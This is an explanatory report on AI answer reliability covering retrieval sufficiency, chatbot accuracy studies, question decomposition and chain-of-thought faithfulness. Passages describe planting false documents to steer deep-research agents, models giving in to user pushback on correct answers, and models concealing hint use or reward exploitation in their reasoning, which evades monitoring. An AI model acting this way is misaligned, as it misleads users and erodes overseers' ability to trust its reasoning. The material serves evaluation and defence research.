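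Another model then grades the answer as correct, as an abstention or as a hallucination, which in this study means an answer that does not match the reference answer. Together, the label and the grade suggest what went wrong:

| Grade | Documents sufficient | Documents insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model probably used the documents | It relied on memory or guessed well |
| Abstained | It missed an answer that was there | It did the right thing, or should have searched again |
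| Wrong | It misread the documents | It guessed |

A guess made from insufficient documents is harder to spot than a guess from memory, because the user sees relevant pages beside it. It is also likely to be wrong. The 2020 RAG system usually gave a wrong answer when none of the passages it retrieved contained the right one. Binary grading still encourages such guesses, because a wrong answer scores no worse than declining to answer.

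Documents can be labelled "sufficient" even if they are false or leave out a necessary condition. For example, a page about the rules in England looks sufficient to someone in Scotland who doesn't know that the rules differ.

### When the document and the model's memory disagree

A model that can answer a question correctly from memory can still give a wrong answer when a supplied document contains one. In *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou examined cases where either the model's answer from memory or the answer in the document was correct, but not both. The table shows how often the models gave each answer. In the remaining cases, the reply matched neither.

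| Model | Document wrong: followed it | Document wrong: kept to memory | Document right: followed it | Document right: kept to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% |

All five models were much more likely to accept a wrong document than to reject a right one, which is a sensible bias if documents are usually right. The balance varied a lot between models. Claude Opus followed wrong documents about half as often as GPT-4o but followed right ones almost exactly as often, so a model can resist wrong documents without also resisting right ones. The comparison is slightly uneven because each model had memorized different facts and so was tested on a different set of conflicts.

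How much this matters depends on how often the documents are right. If they are right in a share a of the disagreements, Claude Opus answers correctly in 0.901a + 0.585(1 − a) of them, while a program that always copied the document would be correct in a share a. The two are equally accurate when a is about 0.86, and for GPT-4o the equivalent figure is about 0.77. The models' memory makes them more accurate than copying when a is below these levels and less accurate when it is above them.

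These are old models, and newer ones may strike a better balance, but recent research on climate questions suggests that the difficulty remains. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* describes a University College London study for UNESCO, presented in November 2026. Even the strongest models were right only 71% to 77% of the time when asked whether new evidence supported or contradicted an established scientific claim.

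A user's objections can make a model abandon a correct answer, just as an opposing document can. In the same study, models answered straightforward climate questions correctly about 90% of the time, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users kept disputing correct answers. All 15 models in that experiment eventually agreed with false claims. In eight out of ten cases where a model switched to a wrong answer, it did so at the first mild objection. The researchers partly blame training that rewards agreeable replies, which is a different cause from trust in documents.

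### One false document in a research report

In July 2026, Zhu, Li and colleagues tested in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* whether good sources outweigh bad ones when a deep research agent reads many pages. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a specific false conclusion and added credible-looking documents supporting it to the pages the agent could find. A report counted as adopting the conclusion only if it endorsed it, not if it merely mentioned or rebutted it. The model that judged the reports agreed with human annotators on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

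The team tested two open-source frameworks, WebThinker and ByteDance's DeerFlow. These programs plan the research and call a language model at each step. Each ran with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. None of the reports reached the false conclusion without the misleading documents, but an average of 54.7% did with one such document.

Adding more false documents made little difference. The average peaked at 61.0% with three and was 58.3% with five. If the agents had been weighing the number of sources on each side, five false documents should have been much more persuasive than one. The false documents' position in the search results hardly mattered either, with averages of 66.2% when they came first and 64.5% when they came last.

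Timing mattered far more. On average, 40.5% of reports adopted the falsehood when the documents entered before the research began, compared with 85.5% when the documents arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Zhu and colleagues suggest that further research gives an agent opportunities to challenge or displace false evidence. Long investigations therefore offer only partial protection.

A document's appearance also affected adoption. Documents attributed to high-authority institutions led to adoption in 61.0% of reports, compared with 46.2% for low-authority ones. Style had a larger effect, with adoption rates of 61.0% for documents that looked like research papers and 37.5% for those that looked like social media posts.

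The framework's design also made a difference. In the standard setting, with three paper-style documents from high-authority institutions, the average was 67.0% for DeerFlow and 55.0% for WebThinker. Zhu and colleagues think one reason may be that DeerFlow passes retrieved documents to its report writer largely intact, while WebThinker compresses them and may lose some of the false evidence. If so, this conflicts with the advice in the previous section. Hirsch and colleagues gave the final writer original extracts to make citations more accurate, but extracts from a false document also preserve its falsehoods.

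Model weakness alone does not explain the result. Intern-S1-Pro, the lowest scorer of the three on a general index of ability, had the highest rate with DeerFlow, at 76%. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, the highest scorer, had the highest rate with WebThinker, at 60%. All three models could also recognize the documents as misleading. The study kept a document only if five models with web search, including these three, had each rejected it when asked about it directly. The same models then accepted the documents' conclusions while writing reports, when nobody had asked them to check the documents.

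An obvious defence is to ask the system to check its information. Zhu and colleagues tried two versions of this on DeerFlow. In one, they added an instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until other reliable evidence confirmed it. In the other, a second agent running on the same model checked and revised the finished report claim by claim.

| Defence | Reports adopting the false conclusion (range across three models) |
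|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57% |
| Check of the finished report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

Using both worked best for two of the models. For Intern-S1-Pro, the combination left the rate at 62%, worse than the instruction alone (57%) or the check alone (58%). Zhu and colleagues point out that the checking agent searched the same collection as the original agent, so it could find the false document again and treat it as confirmation.

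Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, also adopted the false conclusion, in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. But it was much better at discounting weak sources, and the rate fell to 8% when the documents came from low-authority institutions. The team could not alter Gemini's web search, so they supplied the documents through its interface for local sources and left the search on. A system might reasonably give more weight to files a user has chosen, so these figures may not apply to pages it finds itself.

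These rates apply only once a misleading document has reached the agent. The study did not measure how often that happens on the open web, so the rates do not estimate how many research reports are false. The test may also be harder than usual, because some of the false conclusions were about things that do not exist, and few people publish a page to deny something that nobody has claimed.

### Five chatbots, 22 questions, ten weeks

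In ordinary questions about public life, the facts change and the published figures need careful reading, though planted documents are rare. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 such questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and published the first results in October 2026 in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, names the chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek.

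Full Fact's team marked the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, up-to-date information, consistency from day to day, and balance on questions that matter to democracy. The chatbots' answers were often reliable, and none repeated the central falsehoods about some of the more sensitive subjects.

One question was how many migrants reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Most of the chatbots gave correct figures, TRT Haber reports, but on 4 August Gemini answered 12,210. The fact-checkers worked out where the number came from. Gemini had taken the total for the year so far, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals recorded in July:

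14,526 − 2,316 = 12,210

The subtraction is correct, but the total ran to 1 August, so taking away July left January to June plus one extra day. The Home Office count for January to June was 11,884, according to Eastern Eye's *Sharp fall in Channel migrant crossings as government steps up crackdown* (2026), so Gemini's figure was 326 too high, or about 2.7%. If nobody had revised the figures in the meantime, those 326 people arrived on 1 August.

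A reader who checked Gemini's two inputs would have found no error in either, but they were insufficient by the standard of *Sufficient Context* because the answer also required the number of arrivals on 1 August. Gemini did not need to calculate anything, since the Home Office had published the half-year figure more than a month earlier.

Other wrong answers had once been right:

- On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister. Andy Burnham had taken over in July.
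- Several chatbots gave £8.86 a week as a rate of support for asylum seekers. A rate of £9.95 had replaced it in June 2025. Some answers from Gemini and Claude presented the old figure as current.
- Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots correctly answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, on some days and 2022 on others.

An outdated answer can come from an old page or from the model's training data, and readers cannot tell which from the answer. In the football example, the chatbots did not simply lack the knowledge, because they gave the right year on other days. An old page is also hard to recognize as a bad source. A news article from 2025 that calls Starmer the prime minister was accurate when it was published, and no editor will go back to correct it.

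Full Fact also found incomplete answers. Several chatbots presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere, although England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland often have different rules. The source behind such an answer may be official, current and correct about the place it describes.

The study covers only 22 questions about British life, so it cannot give a general error rate. Its results probably overstate the chatbots' accuracy, because most of the examples concern subjects with published official answers. In an earlier Full Fact trial on false claims, the models made dozens of major errors, according to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*.

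### What better source selection would fix

Many of these errors look avoidable. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, wants AI companies to make their models check live, authoritative sources for facts that change. A current government page would have corrected the asylum rate and the name of the prime minister. A date check would at least have shown that an answer relied on an old page.

AI systems could choose their sources better. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. In 35% of their answers about foreign policy, the chatbots cited state-controlled media such as Russia's RT or China's *Global Times*. Such an outlet may be the best source for a government's official position, but ChatGPT's rate of 51% is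 hard to explain by that use alone. Gemini Deep Research accepted documents from low-authority institutions at a low rate, which suggests that a system can learn to discount weak sources.

In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the most effective documents looked like research papers from leading institutions, so choosing sources by apparent authority would favour them instead of stopping them. Forum AI similarly reports that the answers with the most impressive citations were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors. It graded the answers with its own AI model, so this finding needs independent confirmation. A filter would have to check a document's claims as well as its apparent source.

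Some falsehoods also spread before any reliable source exists. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of election chatbot answers contained errors* describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In autumn 2026, Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot repeated a false accusation against a Texas election candidate. After fact-checkers had widely debunked the video behind the accusation, the same tools cited the fact-checkers. Microsoft explained that reliable information had been lacking at first. In that situation, favoring recent pages makes the error more likely, because the newest pages carry the accusation. To avoid it, the model would have to detect that its sources are insufficient and reply that nobody has confirmed the claim.

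A reliable source can still have the wrong scope. An official page about voting in England does not answer a question from a voter in Northern Ireland. To avoid giving that voter the English rule, the model has to detect that the answer depends on where the user lives, and then either request the location or give the rule for each UK nation.

The small-boats answer shows how a date check can fail. Using the newest figures would have meant choosing the running total to 1 August over the half-year count from the beginning of July, although the older figure answered the question. Preferring published official figures to the model's own calculations would have prevented the mistake, but only because the Home Office had published exactly the figure the user wanted. When no one has published the figure needed, the model has to combine figures itself and make sure they cover the same dates.

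## Whether splitting a question removes errors or passes them on

Gemini's wrong figure for small-boat arrivals came from a correct subtraction of two correct numbers. Splitting a question into parts can fail in a similar way, because each part can have a reasonable answer while the whole answer is still wrong. Madhwal and colleagues illustrate their method with the question "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?", which they split into three:

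1. Which countries were the founding members?
2. What is the capital of each of them?
3. Which of those capitals is the northernmost?

The first step has two defensible answers. "Founding members" usually means the six countries that signed the Treaty of Rome in 1957: Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. But the European Union under that name dates from the Maastricht Treaty, which twelve countries signed in 1992. The second step is ambiguous too, because West Germany's capital in 1957 was Bonn, at 50°44′ N, not Berlin.

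| Reading | Northernmost capital | Next | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six of 1957, today's capitals | Berlin, 52°31′ N | Amsterdam, 52°22′ N | Germany |
| The six of 1957, capitals of that year | Amsterdam, 52°22′ N | Brussels, 50°51′ N | Netherlands |
| The twelve of the Maastricht Treaty | Copenhagen, 55°41′ N | Dublin, 53°21′ N | Denmark |

Suppose the user means the twelve countries but the model lists the six. The model can then correctly name all six capitals and pick the northernmost, but still answer "Germany" when the user needed "Denmark".

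The third sub-question also asks for a city, although the user wanted a country. When Madhwal and colleagues use a separate call for each sub-question, they add a final call that gives the model the original question and the whole chain of sub-questions and answers. The model may use only that chain, so it can turn Berlin into Germany but cannot add a country that the first step left out.

### A correct plan without the facts

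In a study published in February 2026, Madhwal and colleagues tested whether splitting questions makes models more accurate. They first discarded questions they found ambiguous and checked every split by hand, which left 1,433 questions from six multi-hop benchmarks. Nine models then answered these from memory in three ways. They answered directly, with all the sub-questions in one call, and with the sub-questions in separate calls.

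| Model and benchmark | Direct | Split, one call | Split, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, Bamboogle | 31.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, HotpotQA | 34.9% | 36.1% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.1, Bamboogle | 84.6% | 87.8% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.1, MuSiQue | 53.9% | 54.3% | 46.1% |

Splitting a question within one call raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy by 26.8 points on Bamboogle but by only 1.2 on HotpotQA. For GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue, it added 0.4 points, or one more correct answer out of 282, while splitting across separate calls lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, or about 22 answers. Results were similar for the other two leading models in the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across these three models and the six benchmarks, one call raised accuracy in 8 of 18 cases and lowered it in 10, while separate calls lowered it in 16.

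Part of the weaker models' gain probably comes from writing out intermediate results, which helps a model that can answer the parts of a question but fails to combine the answers. The direct prompt required a single line with no visible reasoning, while the one-call prompt required every intermediate answer and included worked examples. GPT-5.1 ran with its reasoning set to medium, so it could work through intermediate steps even before giving a "direct" answer. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models already work through the steps in the plan without being told to.

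Splitting a question can correct an answer when the model has every fact it needs but fails to combine them. One baseball question was how many more career home runs the player with the highest slugging percentage in 1954 had than the first African American in Major League Baseball. Answering directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 142. With the sub-questions, it identified Willie Mays and Jackie Robinson, gave their totals as 660 and 141, and subtracted to get the correct answer, 519.

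A model can plan the right sub-questions and still not know the answers. When asked for the father of the father of Anwer Ali, the same model answered the first sub-question, about Ali's father, with "Unknown", so the next sub-question was about the father of "Unknown". The model did no better when it answered the question directly, replying "the grandfather of Anwer Ali".

Splitting can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. When asked directly for the birth date of the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier*, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 5 August 1948. When it had to name the artist first, it chose Keith Parkinson instead of Larry Elmore, then gave a birth date for Parkinson. The plan was correct, but the second step relied on the wrong answer from the first. Madhwal and colleagues suspect that some correct direct answers come from shortcuts, in which a model reaches the answer without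 being able to recall the intermediate facts.

For GPT-5.1, such gains and losses nearly cancelled out. In the cases Madhwal and colleagues sorted, splitting the question within one call corrected a wrong answer in 15.3% and replaced a right one with a wrong one in 17.6%. Both answers were wrong in the other 67.1%. They describe these cases as disagreements between the two answers, but the percentages fit a total of 471 cases, and the published agreement rates imply only about 280 disagreements. The total apparently includes questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer twice. If so, both answers were wrong in fewer than half of the actual disagreements.

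The paper attributes the cases with two wrong answers to missing knowledge, but this may not explain all of them. In one case, the question was about the area of the most populous city in Punjab. GPT-5.1 answered 159 square kilometres directly and 1,772 when it first identified the city as Lahore, while the reference answer was 310. But Punjab is both a province of Pakistan, where Lahore is the largest city, and a state of India, where Ludhiana is. The reference answer probably refers to Ludhiana. If so, the question has the same defect as the one about the European Union, and the filter for ambiguity did not remove it.

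### Disagreement as a warning

Even when splitting does not improve answers, it can help show which are wrong. Madhwal and colleagues propose disagreement-based abstention, in which the system answers the question both directly and by splitting it, then replies "I don't know" if the two answers differ in meaning. The idea is that if a model has learned a fact, it will tend to give the same answer either way, while a guess is more likely to change.

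The method is judged by precision and recall. Precision is the share of declined questions whose direct answer was wrong. Recall is the share of wrong direct answers that the method declined. The table gives the results for GPT-5.1 with the one-call split. The last column is an approximate calculation from the published figures.

| Benchmark | Direct accuracy | Precision | Recall | Questions declined | Accuracy of answers kept |
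|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 85% | 86% | 63% | 11% | 93% |
| Mintaka | 86% | 68% | 32% | 6% | 90% |
| FRAMES | 72% | 66% | 52% | 21% | 82% |
| MuSiQue | 54% | 75% | 59% | 35% | 70% |

On Mintaka, GPT-5.1's direct answers were wrong 68% of the time when the two answers disagreed, compared with 14% overall. Checking for disagreement still missed between 37% and 68% of the errors, because the model often gave the same wrong answer both ways. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.1 declined to answer a third of the questions, and about three in ten of its remaining answers were wrong.

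High error rates make the results for weaker models look better than they are. With separate calls, Llama 3.3 70B had a precision of 86% and a recall of 82% in detecting wrong direct answers on MuSiQue. But 75% of its direct answers there were wrong, so a program that declined every question would have had a precision of 75% and a recall of 100%.

A simpler way to find unstable answers is to ask the same question several times. Madhwal and colleagues sampled seven direct answers and declined to answer if none appeared at least four times. This caught only 5% to 18% of GPT-5.1's errors on the four benchmarks in the table, but four out of seven is a lenient standard that even an unstable answer can meet. In a test with four other models, they chose the best cut-off, which was six or seven matching answers. Splitting the question still gave a better balance of precision and recall for three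 of the models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, repeated asking caught 68% of errors at a precision of 67%, and splitting caught 55% at a precision of 71%. The advantage of splitting over repetition is therefore doubtful for the strongest models.

The one-call split used 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer, and repeated asking used 6.5 times as many. Disagreement-based abstention also needs a correct plan. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote the plans itself, the researchers judged 17 of 120, about one in seven, unusable.

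### When the plan is wrong

A planning error can be harder to notice than a missing fact because it may not produce any false statements. *Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) describes a system that had to find the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. With a strong model as planner, the system first looked up his father, Alexander Montgomerie, and then Alexander's mother, Margaret Montgomerie. With a small model as planner, it first looked up Hugh's mother, Anne Livingstone, and then her parents. Every fact it looked up was accurate, but it answered "Helenor Hay", who was Hugh's maternal grandmother.

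Cai and colleagues assigned planning and searching to different models to find out which matters more. The planner writes sub-questions and decides when to stop, up to a limit of four rounds. A searcher receives one sub-question at a time, without the rest of the conversation, and returns a short report. A third model, always Qwen3-32B, writes the final answer using only the sub-questions and reports. In these tests, from July 2026, the system answered 3,869 questions from five benchmarks using a fixed copy of Wikipedia.

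With the smallest searcher, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, replacing an equally small planner with DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised the share of answers that exactly matched the reference from 27.9% to 39.2%. Replacing the searcher with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as well raised it only to 41.8%. A version of the small searcher that Cai and colleagues had trained for the job also reached 41.8%. They conclude that the quality of the split limits how well the whole system can perform.

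The main comparison of searchers used the strong planner, so it shows only that a good search model adds little when the sub-questions are already clear. The searcher may matter more when the planner is weaker. Replacing the smallest searcher with Qwen3-14B raised exact matches from 32.3% to 36.6% when Qwen3-14B was also the planner, but only from 39.2% to 40.7% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the planner. No test paired a weak planner with a searcher stronger than itself, so the results do not show how far good searching could make up for bad planning. The planner also reads the reports and chooses what to ask next, so its share of the gain reflects more than the initial split.

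A plan can also be logically sound but require facts that the document collection does not contain. In *PRoH*, Zai, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by showing the model part of the collection before it splits a question. They turn the documents into a knowledge hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two people, places or things, and give the model a sketch of the network around the things the question mentions. The system can revise later sub-questions as answers arrive. It can also follow several candidate answers to one sub-question separately, so that one wrong choice does not have to spoil the result. For the European Union question, such a system could carry both lists of founding members forward, although it would still have to choose one answer at the end.

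Zai and colleagues removed one module at a time and tested the system on 200 questions in each of three subject areas. Removing the sketch lowered the word-match score by 4.8 to 5.8 points. Removing the module that matches the question to links in the network lowered it by 3.9 to 8.6 points, and removing the original text behind the links lowered it by 4.7 to 5.6 points. Planning mattered about as much as finding and reading the evidence, in contrast to Cai and colleagues' results.

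These losses do not show what share of the errors each module causes, because the modules evidently compensate for or depend on one another. In agriculture, the losses from removing five modules one at a time add up to about 25 points, but removing all five together caused a loss of only 6.6 points.

### Splitting only when a search fails

A system can also avoid planning errors by splitting less, since a model may write five sub-questions where two would do, as Ammann and colleagues found. Kim, Park and Han (2026), in *Hi-Q*, a paper from August, describe a system that splits a question only after a search has failed to settle it:

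1. The system retrieves five passages for the question and tries to answer from them. If it finds an answer, it stops.
2. Otherwise, the model splits the question into two. The part that the other depends on comes first.
3. A further call checks whether the two parts together still ask for what the original asked, and rewrites them if they do not.
4. The system treats the first part as a new question, starting again at step 1. It then rewrites the second part to include what it found and handles that in the same way. It can split up to four levels deep.
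5. The model combines the results into an answer.

Kim and colleagues tested whether a bad first split spoils the final answer. For each of 1,000 MuSiQue questions, GPT-4o-mini wrote one, two or three different first splits, and the system followed each split to an answer and took a vote among the answers. Voting should have helped a lot if bad first splits often caused wrong answers that another split would have avoided. The exact-match rate rose only from 37.4% with one split to 38.3% with two and 39.0% with three, while the cost rose to 2.6 times the original. They infer that early splitting errors rarely survive, because the system tends to find no answer to a badly chosen sub-question and then splits it again or repairs it.

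The gain may be small for other reasons. The same model wrote all the splits, so they may share a misunderstanding that voting would confirm. Voting can also reject the only correct answer. Kim and colleagues do not report how often at least one of the three answers was right, which would show how much a better choice among the splits could have gained. On MuSiQue, the system answered about half the questions without splitting them, so voting could affect only the rest.

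Other tests give more direct evidence that the order and timing of the splits matter. On smaller document collections, Hi-Q averaged 57.9% exact matches across three benchmarks. The average fell to 51.5% when the system wrote all its sub-questions at the start, and to 47.1% when it ignored which part depended on which. In a sample of 300 questions, splitting every question lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 57.3%, probably because some questions lost a condition when they were split.

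The check on the split contributed less. It rewrote 15% to 19% of the splits, depending on the benchmark, but removing it lowered the word-match score on MuSiQue by only 0.7 points. Either the system recovered from most of the bad splits without the check, as Kim and colleagues argue, or many of the splits it rewrote were already good enough.

Errors still accumulate along a chain. Hi-Q's word-match score on MuSiQue was 64.3 for questions with two steps, 55.2 for three and 39.2 for four. By contrast, on questions that Kim and colleagues built to combine separate facts, accuracy stayed between 95% and 99% as the number of facts rose from two to five. Searching was easier for those questions, with only three misleading passages for each correct one. Given correct plans, the system was right 98.5% of the time when it combined the facts two at a time, but only 71.0% when it combined them all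 at once. A model could therefore make a mistake when comparing the latitudes of twelve capitals in a single step, even if it has every latitude right.

### Why the studies reach different results

The main difference is whether the system can search. In Madhwal and colleagues' test, a sub-question could only draw on facts the model had already learned. In Hi-Q, each sub-question is a new search query. Kim and colleagues looked at MuSiQue questions that the first search had left unresolved, excluding those with faulty benchmark data. The five passages retrieved for the original question included all the necessary ones in only 7.9% of cases, compared with 42.7% for five passages chosen from the sub-question searches. Splitting a question can therefore help the system find a missing fact, if the fact is in the collection and the sub-question is a better query for it.

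A strong model gained from splitting in one study but not in another because the tasks differed. In Cai and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the reference answer 37.2% of the time when it did all the work in one conversation, and 41.8% when it planned and passed the searches to separate copies of itself. Splitting helped it find and read documents. GPT-5.1, which did not gain, had no documents to find or read because its test was closed-book.

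Cai and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both used search, but they seem to disagree about how much damage a bad plan does. Cai and colleagues replaced a weak planner with a stronger one, which may correctly interpret a phrase such as "paternal grandmother" that the weak one misinterprets. Kim and colleagues generated more splits with a single model, which may repeat the same misinterpretation every time. Both results can hold if many planning errors come from phrases the model consistently misinterprets and few from an unlucky choice of split.

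A stronger planner may also add facts from memory. Kim and colleagues noticed that when GPT-5 rewrote sub-questions, it often inserted names that no search had returned. Cai and colleagues excluded 256 questions that the planner had answered without any search, but the planner could still have put remembered names into sub-questions for the rest. Some of the 11 points they attribute to better splitting may therefore come from better memory.

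Hi-Q's main safeguard is to try to answer each question from the passages before splitting it. This works well against sub-questions that have no answer. When Kim and colleagues altered 50 questions to make them unanswerable, Hi-Q declined to answer 49 of them. But "Who was Hugh Montgomerie's mother?" has an answer, and the search finds it, so this safeguard would not have stopped the mistake about his grandmother. Only the check that compares the split with the original question could have caught it.

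The three sub-questions about the European Union would pass even that check, because the ambiguous phrase "founding members" comes from the original question. To avoid the error, the system would have to name the treaty it is using, either in the first sub-question or in the answer, so that a user who meant the other treaty could see the mismatch.

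## Whether explanations reveal errors

Suppose an AI answers a question about the European Union's founding members and names a treaty as its basis. This explanation helps the user catch an error only if the treaty actually determined the answer and the user reads closely enough to notice when the two don't match.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, but a faithful explanation can still be false. When Gemini 2.5 Pro named the wrong cover artist for *The Savage Frontier* and then gave that man's birth date, its written steps probably showed how it had reached the date. A reader who didn't know the real artist would not have noticed the error.

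### Planting a hint

One way to test faithfulness is to give the model a reason to pick a particular answer and see whether its explanation mentions that reason. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023. In one version, they gave the model worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. In another, the user suggested an answer. According to Anthropic's 2023 study of question decomposition, which repeated both tests, the always-A examples lowered Claude 1.0's accuracy by 4.7 percentage points in Turpin's experiments, even though the model wrote out its reasoning. The explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

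Later studies turned the idea into a score. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, starts with questions that the model answers correctly and adds a hint that points to a wrong answer:

acknowledgement rate = (answers switched to the hinted one, with the hint's influence acknowledged) / (answers switched to the hinted one)

If hints change 40 answers and the reasoning admits their influence in 10 of those cases, the rate is 25%.

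In 2025, Anthropic ran a test of this kind on reasoning models, putting six types of hint into multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion from the user or an answer in the question's metadata (Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the model used one, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. Unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length is not a sign of honesty. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, it disclosed this in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

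Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. The rate at which explanations acknowledged a hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Three methods of deciding whether an explanation had acknowledged a hint gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases, so small differences between models mean little.

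Users often see less than these tests examine, because many skip the "thinking" and read only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) checked both parts in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the model. The thinking referred to the hint but the answer did not in 55.4% of cases, both referred to it in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. The study counted keywords, and a passage can mention a hint without identifying it as the reason for the answer. These figures may therefore overstate how often the thinking discloses the hint's influence, but the gap between the two parts is still very large.

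### Changing the reasoning

Another test changes the explanation but not the question. In a 2023 study, Anthropic researchers took a finished chain of reasoning, had the model insert a mistake into one step and rewrite the steps after it, and then asked for the answer again. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have been using its reasoning, or it may have corrected the mistake in a later step.

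Ansh Radhakrishnan's team tested whether splitting a question makes the reasoning more faithful. They compared a chain of thought with answering sub-questions in a single call and in separate calls, using a model related to Claude 1.3 and 300 questions from each of four sets. The last column shows how much accuracy fell when the user suggested a wrong answer.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion |
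|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 79.7% | – | 16.6 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions, one call | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions, separate calls | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

Answering the sub-questions in separate calls did best on both tests of faithfulness. This keeps the user's suggestion out of the sub-questions, but the suggestion can still influence the calls that split the question and combine the results, which probably explains the remaining loss of 9.2 points. Answering the sub-questions in one call was more faithful than a chain of thought on one test and less faithful on the other, so the two tests do not measure the same property.

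Separate calls brought an improvement, but their answers were 4.2 points less accurate than those from a chain of thought, though still 2.1 points more accurate than direct answers. The trade-off may differ with current models, but Madhwal and colleagues also found that separate calls usually lowered the accuracy of strong models.

An explanation is worth reading when the model relies on its written steps to reach the answer, but this reliance also passes errors from one step to the next. A planted mistake changes the final answer more often when the model relies on its steps, and a mistake the model makes by itself presumably does too.

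### Hints that take working out

Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model can't hide its use of a hint if following the hint takes a calculation too hard for a single pass, because it has to write the calculation down where a reader can see it. They tested only Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe repeated the experiment on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (October 2026).

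Each model received 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer correctly, each with a hint pointing to a wrong answer in a block of metadata. A simple hint gave the letter of the wrong option. A complex hint gave it as an expression such as (X + D) mod 4, where A = 0, B = 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 and points to option C.

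The researchers counted how often a model followed the hint without disclosing it, and subtracted how often it chose the same option with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 points for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B at 17 points, but it was given a different type of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often and almost always showed the working.

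Some models could solve certain complex hints without writing anything but usually wrote out their working anyway, so need alone doesn't explain why they did it. Dhoot and colleagues warn that models could stop showing their working if developers trained them to get past a monitor. The researchers also can't tell whether models ignored complex hints because they failed to solve them or because they were less inclined to follow a hint once they had to reason about it.

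The result is encouraging for checking calculations, but less so for catching factual errors. A model can recall a wrong birthday or accept a false statement from a web page without writing out any steps, so these errors resemble simple hints. The standard of disclosure was also easier to meet for complex hints, because the reasoning only had to show the calculation.

Retrieval may make the problem worse. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models identically worded information about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which is how search results and stored emails reach a model. In one scenario, about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the information suggested that the user was liberal or conservative.

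When an answer followed the user's preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. All 15 models recorded this less often when the information came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. There was a related gap in how often models followed the preference silently, and instructing them to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed it for only seven models. These questions were about opinions, so the figures may not carry over to facts. If they do, the false documents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment could influence a report without the agent's reasoning clearly showing it.

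### What explanations do to readers

Even a faithful explanation is of little use if readers trust it whether or not it is right. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people in the United States. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, after reading a reply from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each reply came with an explanation, three links to real and mostly accurate sources, both, or neither.

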